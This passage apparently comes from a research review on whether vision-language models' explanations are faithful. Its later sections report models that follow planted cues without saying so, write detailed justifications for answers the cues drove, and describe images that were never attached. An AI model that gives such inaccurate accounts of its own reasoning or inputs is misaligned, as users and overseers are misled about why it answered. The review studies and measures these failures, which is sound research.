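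These studies looked at models that choose short answers from a list. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to VLMs that write a chain of thought. They wanted information from the relevant region to reach the answer through the written reasoning rather than directly.

Their method uses the model's attention weights to compute a saliency map, which assigns an attribution to each patch of the image. It multiplies the attention from each word of the reasoning to each patch by the attention from the answer to that word. For example, if the attention weight from the word "board" to a patch is 0.3, and the weight from the answer "surfboard" to "board" is 0.5, the product is 0.15. The method adds up these products, taking into account how much the information from each patch raises the answer's score.

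For training, Gong and colleagues used 8,080 questions with boxes around the region needed to answer them. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Accuracy:** 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and answer are in the right format and 0 otherwise.
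- **Saliency:** the share of the saliency map that lies inside the box, from 0 to 1.

The base model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the saliency inside the boxes on test questions, and how often the most salient point was inside them.

| | Saliency inside the box | Top point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

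The same training without the saliency reward produced more than half of the improvement over the base model. After the full training, about 70% of the saliency was still outside the box. Adding the saliency reward raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5 points.

Because the training directly rewarded a high score on this map, an independent check is important. Gong and colleagues added noise to either the relevant region or the background and measured the effect on accuracy. Compared with the base model, Saliency-R1 lost more accuracy from noise in the relevant region and less from noise in the background. This is better evidence than the map that the answers had come to depend on the right region. Training with randomly placed boxes, the equivalent of Shrestha and colleagues' control, would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on placing them correctly.

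### Evidence that the model has but does not use

Training a model to depend on a region can help only if its representation of that region contains the necessary information. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that research on older VQA models wrongly assumed it did. Features from an object detector often differ from what is in the picture, so a model directed to the right region might still get the wrong information. They report that the training methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this mismatch.

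In current VLMs, the information often seems to be present. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about an object's color, material or shape. They wanted to separate errors in which the model did not represent the evidence from errors in which it represented the evidence but did not use it.

To do this, they trained a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the VLM's internal representations. For a question about a yellow car, the probe examines the representations of the image patches that show the car. At each layer, it converts them into a ranking of the words in the VLM's vocabulary and checks how often "yellow" ranks above the other colors. It then combines the results from all layers to predict whether the VLM has represented the color. A second probe checks whether the VLM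 has located the car.

When the VLMs were wrong, the probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. The probes can be mistaken, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on how often the evidence was present. They added noise to the object in each picture, which should make the probes fail more often. For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% with the noise. If the probes fail at least that often when the evidence is missing, then it was missing in at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of the errors. In at least 77.5% of them, LLaVA therefore failed to use evidence that was present. The equivalent figure for Qwen is 61.0%.

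These bounds depend on that assumption, and a probe can also rely on context. Representations of the patches that show an object may contain information from the rest of the picture, so a probe might find "yellow" there because of something nearby. Veikherman and colleagues therefore tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing their attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probes detect something real, although three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained. The method requires someone to mark the object first, and the experiments covered only two small models.

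The distinction matters for explanations of wrong answers. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a red traffic light as green, as the 2016 version of PJ-X did in one of its explanations. Such a model may have represented the light as red and produced "green" for some other reason. The explanation "the light is green" would then misdescribe the picture and wrongly suggest that the model had misperceived the color.

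### From the right region to a faithful sentence

The explanation "because of the board" is faithful only if the board contributed to the answer, so better training can make explanations more accurate without changing how the model writes them. By Reich and colleagues' figures, 27% of UpDown's correct answers passed FPVG, and 34% did when it was trained with VisFIS. Suppose a separate generator explained each correct answer by naming the objects that annotators had marked as relevant. If FPVG were a perfect measure, the share of explanations that named what the answer depended on would rise from 27% to 34% with no change to the generator.

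But the generator would write the same kind of sentence for the other 66%, so a reader could not tell which ones were accurate. Even if the model always used the board, the generator might mention the board only because the sea was in view.

Saliency-R1 links the answer more closely to the reasoning, because it rewards responses in which the words carry information from the relevant region to the answer. But the saliency reward does not depend on what the words mean. "There are waves behind him, so it is probably a surfboard" gets the same saliency reward as "he is holding a board" if the same share of the saliency is inside the box.

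## From 2020: rating explanations with and without the image

"He is holding a board" sounds like a good reason to answer "surfboard" even to someone who hasn't seen the image. People's ratings of an explanation may therefore depend mostly on how well it fits the question and the answer. Since 2020, several groups have tested this by withholding the image, or some of the information in it, from the people who judge explanations or from the models that write them.

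### Rating rationales without looking

In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020), Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues had crowd workers rate rationales from several versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that takes only text. The basic version received the question and the correct answer but no information about the image. The other versions also received the output of a vision program that detected objects, identified the main activity, or inferred people's intentions and what might happen next.

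The examples came from VCR, e-SNLI-VE, and VQA-E, a dataset whose explanations a program extracted from image captions. Three workers judged whether a rationale supported the answer for about 250 examples from each dataset, in one round with the image and in another without looking at it. Workers also judged whether the rationale mentioned anything neither visible nor likely to be in the scene. In the table, "GPT-2 with vision" is whichever version did best when workers used the image.

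| | Supports the answer, without the image | Supports the answer, with the image | No unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VCR** | | | |
| Basic GPT-2 | 71% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-2 with vision | 74% | 61% | 70% |
| Human explanations | 91% | 87% | 92% |
| **VQA-E** | | | |
| Basic GPT-2 | 68% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-2 with vision | 69% | 63% | 71% |
| Human explanations | 64% | 67% | 89% |
| **e-SNLI-VE, picture contradicts the sentence** | | | |
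| Basic GPT-2 | 74% | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-2 with vision | 70% | 61% | 62% |
| Human explanations | 80% | 81% | 68% |
| **e-SNLI-VE, picture supports the sentence** | | | |
| Basic GPT-2 | 46% | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-2 with vision | 39% | 38% | 73% |
| Human explanations | 74% | 77% | 88% |

In three of the four groups, ratings of the basic model's explanations fell by 17 to 28 points when workers used the image, while ratings of the human explanations changed little. A high rating given without the image therefore shows only that an explanation fits the question and the answer. On VQA-E, workers who ignored the image rated the basic model's explanations slightly above the human ones.

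About half the time, workers who could see the picture accepted a rationale from a model that had no information about it. These rationales matched the picture because the model guessed what such pictures usually contain.

The last group is an exception because people wrote its explanations for text captions, which researchers later replaced with pictures. One explanation says a dog is playing because it is jumping, but "jumping" comes from a caption that the model never receives.

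All these rationales justify the correct answer, whatever a model would have said, so there is no model decision for them to be faithful to. Marasović and colleagues defined their task as explaining a model's behavior as if it were a person's, and warned that such explanations can persuade users to trust an unreliable model.

### A defect that explanations did not expose

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what a VQA system cannot do. They gave the systems grayscale images but showed participants the color versions, without telling participants about the difference. PJ-X and a newer system, NLX-GPT, answered questions from VQA-X. NLX-GPT and a related system, Uni-NLX, answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

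The grayscale test used only questions that a system answered correctly with the color image and incorrectly with the grayscale one, so the missing color should account for each error. Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw the answers with explanations. For each item, they rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. If the explanations exposed the defect, the rating for colors should have been low and the other ratings should not have dropped. The table shows the grayscale results, averaged over the four combinations of system and dataset.

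| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colors | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognizes materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the general scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colors, which the systems could not detect. People evidently thought better of a system with an explanation even when it had just given a wrong answer. Explanations did help people single out color a little. The rating for colors was 0.26 points below the average for the other three abilities without explanations, and 0.37 points below it with them.

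Participants still correctly rejected the grayscale answers in about 88% of judgments without explanations and 90% of those with them, so their false impression was about the system's abilities.

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of its actual performance, but their results for color images do not support this. With those images, the average competence rating fell from 4.48 without explanations to 4.29 with them, and explanations raised ratings only when the answers were wrong. PJ-X's rating fell the most, from 4.50 to 3.71, probably because its explanations were worse.

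The defect was hard to see in the explanations partly because the systems kept naming colors. When asked what season it was in a grayscale picture of a park, NLX-GPT answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry." It probably wrote "green" because trees usually are, since the image contained no color. Automatic comparison with human explanations didn't reveal the problem either, because the scores for color and grayscale images differed by at most 0.02.

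The test was hard partly because each participant saw a mixture of systems, some with color and some without, and so could not get to know any one of them. Someone who used the same defective system every day might well notice the defect.

### When explanations do help

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. Park and colleagues had found that explanations help people judge whether a model answered correctly, and *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported something similar. Its 90 participants predicted whether a VQA system would answer a question correctly. Some saw no explanations, while others saw maps of the system's attention, the objects it had weighted most, short descriptions of those objects, or a combination.

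People given explanations made better predictions, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. The test treated the 10,513 predictions as independent, although they came from 15 people in each of six groups, so the result is probably less certain than the test suggests.

The two findings are compatible. Alipour and colleagues built their explanations from the system's attention weights, so when the system attended to the wrong place, people could see it. NLX-GPT learned its explanations from human sentences, which sound much the same whether or not the system has seen the evidence. Alipour and colleagues also showed people the correct answer after each prediction, so people could learn to predict when the system would fail, which is easier than working out why.

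A small recent study, *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), offers similar evidence. It tested a system that answers questions about documents and highlights the regions it used. From the highlighted regions alone, 17 participants could recover the correct answer 88% of the time when the system was right, but only 15% of the time when it was wrong. These explanations are unusually easy to check because the answer is often printed in the highlighted region.

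### Helping people who cannot see the image

Participants in the grayscale study could compare the explanation with the picture, but a blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph cannot. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two scores to show such users alongside an explanation.

Visual Fidelity measures how much of the explanation is true of the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

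Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers:

1. A program hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation.
2. GPT-4o combines the question with each possible answer to form a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon."
3. A separate language model estimates the probability that the explanation implies each statement.
4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.

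In one example, a model answers that a photograph was taken at noon, when the correct answer is afternoon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building but not the time shown, and wrongly describes the shadows as those of a midday sun. Half of the details match the image, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with probability 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so Contrastiveness is 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

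This product was on average 0.16 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones across three models and three datasets. An existing score for how well an explanation agrees with common sense differed by only 0.01 between correct and wrong answers, so a sensible-sounding explanation was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

He and colleagues then asked people to judge a model's answers without seeing the images. On questions from A-OKVQA, which require everyday knowledge, showing the product of the scores with the explanation, rather than the explanation alone, raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude cases in which people said they were unsure. People did about as well when the same number was labeled the AI's "confidence".

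The scores have some weaknesses. Two experts rated 100 explanations and agreed only moderately with each other about contrastiveness, and about as well with the automatic score. On A-OKVQA, the probability that one small model, LLaVA-1.5, gave to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the scores did, although it was less useful on harder questions. On VizWiz, which contains questions from blind people, the scores often failed for GPT-4o, partly because the dataset counted valid answers as wrong. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's "wrong" answers with high Visual Fidelity and found 12 acceptable.

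Neither score uses information about how the model reached its answer. On A-OKVQA and VizWiz, He and colleagues had the models answer first and explain afterward. They say this order ensures that the explanation reflects the model's line of thought, but it makes the explanation post hoc.

In the seaside example, the scores would help flag wrong answers but would be a poor test of faithfulness. When Model B answers "surfboard" and the man is holding a paddle, "he is holding a board" is false, so its Visual Fidelity should be low. When he is holding a surfboard, the same explanation should score well on both measures, even though the model based its answer on the sea. The faithful explanation, "there are waves behind him," would be true but would do less to rule out a paddle, so its Contrastiveness would probably be lower.

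### Checking every step of the reasoning

A chain of thought contains many claims about the image, and a wrong one can be easy to miss when the final answer is right. Uppaal and colleagues check these claims with Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model first describes the image. It then divides the chain into perception steps, which are claims about the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions, and judges whether each perception step is true of the image.

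They tested four small models, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason at length. They also tried to correct errors by giving each model up to three chances to rewrite any perception step that Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged as false before continuing. The arrows show the change from the original chains to the corrected ones.

| Model | Test | False perception steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
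| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Answer accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model describes the picture correctly. On MMVP, OpenVLThinker gave the most correct answers before correction but also made the most false perception steps, while MM-Eureka had the fewest of both.

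The fall in false steps is less impressive than it looks, because two closely related models detected the errors and scored the result. Claude 4 Sonnet's counts of false steps also agreed only fairly well (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect) with those of two annotators from the research team.

The changes in accuracy are better evidence, since they do not depend on the judge's opinion. In five of the six rows, accuracy rose when the model rewrote its false steps, which suggests that some answers depended on the written reasoning. But a request to rewrite a step also signals that a stronger model found a mistake there, and the gain may come partly from that hint.

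### Describing images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) went further and sent models 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no picture attached. They call it a mirage when a model answers as though it could see an image, without mentioning that the image is missing or expressing any doubt.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best available in late 2025 but no longer are. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

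The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the structures found in that tissue.

These questions presuppose a picture, so a model might reasonably assume that the user attached one, but it could still reply that no image has arrived. Otherwise, a patient whose photograph of a mole fails to upload may get a diagnosis of melanoma. Mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps than when researchers accessed the models directly, although adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought them back.

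Asadi and colleagues also tested models on standard benchmarks without the images. The table is based on their results for microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and university subjects (MMMU-Pro). Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
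| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when tested on six benchmarks without the images. This figure is not adjusted for lucky guesses. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that normally scores 70% on it would score 50% by guessing at random, which is about 71% of its usual accuracy. However, guessing cannot explain the scores on MedXpertQA-MM, where each question has five options.

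The paper also reports that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. According to the table, this is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. It was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, as one would hope of a model that uses the picture.

Without images, models usually described an image that would justify their answer, rather than saying that they were relying on the question's wording or on general knowledge. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote when given the image. They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. This model outscored radiologists and the leading VLMs on new questions from the same benchmark, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable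 from the reference ones.

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects than when it had not been told, and better in five. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it can see an image, but not when it is asked to guess.

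That is possible, but the experiment covered only one model, and the two conditions differed in more than one way because the instruction to guess also told the model to write down its reasons. The experiment does show that asking a model to guess, the usual way to find questions that do not need an image, can miss some of them.

The researchers' remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. A model that relies partly on the text will do especially badly on the remaining questions, because the procedure keeps only those on which a guess from the text is wrong. The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can hardly use images.

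### True at every step

Suppose Model B writes a longer explanation for one of the surfboard pictures: "The man is standing on a beach. He is holding a long, flat board. The board is taller than he is. So it is a surfboard." If these statements are all true, the explanation should do well on nearly every measure in this section, even though Model B would have answered "surfboard" whatever the man was holding. Raters should accept it with or without the image, Visual Fidelity should be 1, and a judge that checks each step should find no errors.

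Removing the whole image would not reveal this either. Model B could no longer rely on the sea, so its answer would probably change. That change would show that the model uses the image, but not that it uses the wrong part.

Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can bypass the written reasoning, and their check cannot detect this. To find out whether the board affected Model B's answer, someone would have to change the board but not the sea.

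## From 2023: whether written reasoning admits the cue that swayed the answer

Researchers can also add a cue to a question that pushes a model toward a particular answer, then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the cue. Because they added the cue themselves, they can compare the model's answers with and without it to see when it changed the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this with text questions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the experiments. Turpin and colleagues put solved multiple-choice examples in the prompts, with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.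 The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

Newer models mention planted cues more often, but far from always. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backward from the hint to find an intermediate value that fit.

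### Helpful and misleading versions of a picture question

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the method to images. They started with 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with one object in a red box and the other in a blue box. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favoring the correct answer and one with the same cue favoring the wrong answer.

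Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint, asterisks around one option, or the order of the options. Others were in the picture, such as a hint printed on it, a thicker box around one object, or the left-right arrangement of the objects. None of them is evidence about distance, so a model that ignored them would do equally well on both versions. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the versions.

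Suppose a model gets 60 questions right in both versions, 20 right only with the helpful cue, 5 right only with the misleading cue, and 15 wrong in both. It is right on 80 helpful versions and 65 misleading ones, so the gap is 15 points. To check that a gap was not just noise, Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two versions gave different results:

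χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is 20 and b is 5, so χ² is 225/25, or 9. That is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

They then examined the reasoning for the 20 questions on which the answer had moved with the cue. GPT-4.1 read each chain of thought and put it in one of three classes:

- **Relied:** the model gave its answer at least partly because of the cue.
- **Discarded:** the model mentioned the cue but would have given the same answer without it.
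- **Unmentioned:** the model did not mention the cue.

GPT-4.1 judged this from the written reasoning alone. Because the answer had moved with the cue, Balasubramanian and colleagues counted only the "relied" class as faithful. This is a little too strict. In the example, five answers moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that about five of the 20 may also have moved by chance. The explanations for those five would not be wrong to omit the cue.

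GPT-4.1 also marked reasoning as inconsistent if it contradicted itself or did not support the final answer. In one case, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue was misleading. A reader can notice the inconsistency without knowing the cue, so it could serve as a warning. But it was less common with cues in the picture, which models were also less likely to mention.

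### Which cues the models mentioned

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had smaller accuracy gaps and mentioned the cues much more often than the others. Ordinary models and those trained to imitate written reasoning almost never mentioned them, however large the gap. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and Balasubramanian and colleagues had to prompt Gemini to include its reasoning in its reply.

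Even the reasoning models mentioned text cues more often than visual ones, and obvious cues more often than subtle ones. They hardly ever mentioned box thickness or left-right position. They were more likely to mention a cue when it favored the wrong answer, perhaps because it then conflicted with the evidence in the image. Adding solved examples that all followed the cue did not make them mention it more often.

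The same study also tested text models with an ordering cue like the one from 2023, in which the correct answer always came first in the examples. Newer reasoning models still rarely mentioned the cue.

### Birds on the wrong background

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested scene context, which boxes and asterisks are not, using Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The model has to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The background suggests the right answer in typical pictures and the wrong one in misleading pictures. Of these experiments, this is the closest to Model B and the sea.

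They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and asked whether the person's hair was blond. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so the typical group contains blond women and non-blond men, and the misleading group contains the rest. The "cites" column shows how often GPT-4.1 judged that the model's reasoning relied on the background. The equivalent figure for gender on CelebA was 1% for QVQ-72B and zero for every other model.

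| | Waterbirds, typical | Waterbirds, misleading | Cites background | CelebA, typical | CelebA, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72% | 54% | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 98% | 85% | 72% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93% | 34% | 67% | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% |
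| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% |
| VLM-R1 | 93% | 29% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% | 62% | 88% | 93% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 86% | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% |

All twelve models did worse when the background was misleading. Four scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background must have drawn them to the wrong answer. Better image processing can reduce reliance on the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report more than 90% accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds pictures, even though every bird in the training data had its usual background. But their method concerns how a system represents images and does not address how a model explains its answers.

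The high rates in the "cites" column are encouraging. Even models that almost never mentioned a thick box or a written hint often wrote that they had used the background. A calculation shows how well these statements fit the answers. Suppose the background decides a share f of a model's answers, and the bird decides the rest, with accuracy a. The model's accuracy is then f + (1 − f)a on typical pictures and (1 − f)a on misleading ones, a gap of f.

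For Gemini 2.5 Pro, f is 7%, yet the model cited the background at a rate of 70%. The paper does not specify which responses that rate covers, so it is unclear whether 70% is excessive. The rule from the first experiment cannot apply, because Waterbirds pictures do not come in pairs. If the rate covers all responses, Gemini cited the background ten times as often as the background decided its answer. If the rate covers only errors on misleading pictures, 70% is about right, because Gemini was wrong on 10% of those pictures and the background accounts for seven of those ten percentage points.

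For some other models, the rate at which they cited the background matches neither the share of all answers that the background decided nor its share of errors on misleading pictures. The background decided about 48% of Llama-3.2V's answers and 94% of its errors on misleading pictures, but the model cited it at a rate of only 41%. For InternVL2.5-8B, the calculated shares are 18% and 39%, and the citation rate was 81%. Across the twelve models, the size of the gap has almost no correlation (about −0.1) with how often a model cited the background.

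The calculation assumes that each answer depends on either the bird or the background, but not both. A model may use both, in which case mentioning the background is accurate even if the bird alone would have been enough. The rates still show that models do cite the background, but not that they cite it in the cases where it affected the answer.

### Why gender went unmentioned

Balasubramanian and colleagues contrast the Waterbirds results with those on CelebA, where almost no model's reasoning relied on gender. But omitting gender is a fault only if gender affected the answer, and the CelebA gaps are much smaller, with VLM-R1 even doing better on the misleading group.

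The paper does not give the number of portraits, which matters for gaps of this size. Under the paper's test for unpaired groups, the largest gap, ten points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, would be significant with about 90 portraits in each group. The two-point gap for InternVL2.5-8B would need about 1,700 in each. The groups may also differ in difficulty, for example if blond men more often have hair of an intermediate shade. When a model's gap is only two points, reasoning that never cites gender may accurately explain nearly all its answers, but a ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the reasoning leaves out an influence of gender.

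It is also unclear how often the models mentioned gender in passing. The paper reports that many did, but also that few responses on these datasets fell into the "discarded" class. GPT-4.1 may have ignored phrases like "the man in the picture", which mention gender without using it as a reason.

To explain the contrast, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. A user's hint or a bird's surroundings would be a plausible reason for an answer, unlike the thickness of a box or, when the question is about hair color, a person's gender. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why the rates differ.

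They also describe gender as a subtle cue, which is a different explanation. A model might leave out a cue because it is hard to detect or because it would look like a bad reason. Either reason could apply to the thickness of a box. But apparent gender is usually obvious in a close-up portrait, so if the models did use gender, the CelebA results would favor the second explanation.

A proper test would change how reasonable a cue seems without changing its influence. For example, researchers could tell a model that someone had pasted the birds onto backgrounds at random. If the accuracy gap stayed the same but the model stopped citing the background, the hypothesis would gain support. If the gap shrank as well, the warning would have changed how the model answered, and the test would be inconclusive. Researchers could also train two copies of a model, each on a different but equally reliable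 cue, such as a natural background and a colored frame, and compare how often each copy mentions its cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not train a cue into a model in any of their experiments.

If the hypothesis is right, Waterbirds is a case where a model can easily admit the cue. Waterbirds do live near water, so the setting is a plausible reason for the answer, and the word "waterbird" itself suggests it. The sea is a much weaker reason for saying that a man is holding a surfboard. A model might therefore cite the background when identifying birds but not surfboards, even if it relied on the background equally for both.

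### Fewer silent errors, more errors

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acknowledging a misleading cue is associated with resisting it, defined as not choosing the wrong answer that the cue recommends. A model that mentions the cue may seem safer than one that does not, since it could have noticed the cue and rejected it.

In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered multiple-choice questions about the colors of polygons. The researchers marked a wrong option in the image without changing the shapes or their colors. In a second version, they also recommended that option in the text. They used only the 50 scenes where the model answered correctly without any cue and gave a valid answer in both cued versions. A language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned each cue. It agreed with human labels on 54 of 55 judgments about image cues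 and all 58 about text cues.

| | Image cue only | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue silently | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mentioning one | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text cue cut silent errors from 40 to 6, but total errors rose from 44 to 49, leaving the model wrong on all but one of the scenes. Counting only silent errors would make the model seem much more trustworthy.

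Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 named only the text cue, three only the image cue, five both and six neither. So 41 left out the image cue, a mark that had been enough by itself to produce 44 errors. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether the model failed to recognize the mark as a recommendation or used it without reporting it.

The fall in silent errors is much too large to be due to chance, but the rise in total errors is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but it includes zero after correcting for all the study's comparisons, and the researchers chose this comparison as their main one after the fact. Two of the other three open models showed the same pattern on polygons. On COCO photographs with recolored objects, total errors and silent errors both rose in all four models.

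Asking the model to be more open didn't reliably help. In another test, the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still followed the cue in 39. On 65 recolored photographs, the share of errors rose from 83% to 95%. In a version with only a text cue, the researchers attributed the recommendation to an earlier annotator who might be wrong. Silent errors fell from 39 to 5 of 49 scenes, but total errors stayed at 43.

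These open models are small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also ran a few tests on commercial models, with both kinds of cue present. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it followed them on none of 48 recolored photographs. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 19 of 21 questions of the first type and did not mention them in four of those cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that models still followed cues without mentioning them in late 2026, and that this depends heavily on the task.

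These results don't show that mentioning a cue causes errors. The text cue made the recommendation both stronger and easier to mention, and either change could have raised the error rate. To separate them, Rahimiakbar and colleagues propose keeping the cues fixed, varying only the instruction to disclose them, and having people label whether each explanation endorses or rejects the cue.

### Recommendations and surroundings

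Scene context differs from these planted cues, so the results are only limited evidence about it. A mark next to option C points to a specific answer but carries no information about the color of a polygon, so a model that follows it is relying on someone's suggestion. The sea doesn't single out an answer, but surfboards really are more common there, and a model that relies on it is using a shortcut that is often right.

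A planted cue is also a separate item that the model can easily name. The sea may instead influence the answer by making a paddle's features look more like a surfboard's in the model's internal representation, which would leave the model with no distinct cue to report. Its reasoning might then describe a board that isn't there, and an instruction to disclose cues would be even less useful than it was for the polygons.

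Researchers can remove a planted cue and leave the original question intact. Removing the sea from a photograph, by contrast, changes the image and may also remove legitimate evidence. Studies that edit the evidence a model cites face this difficulty, which hint experiments largely avoid.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

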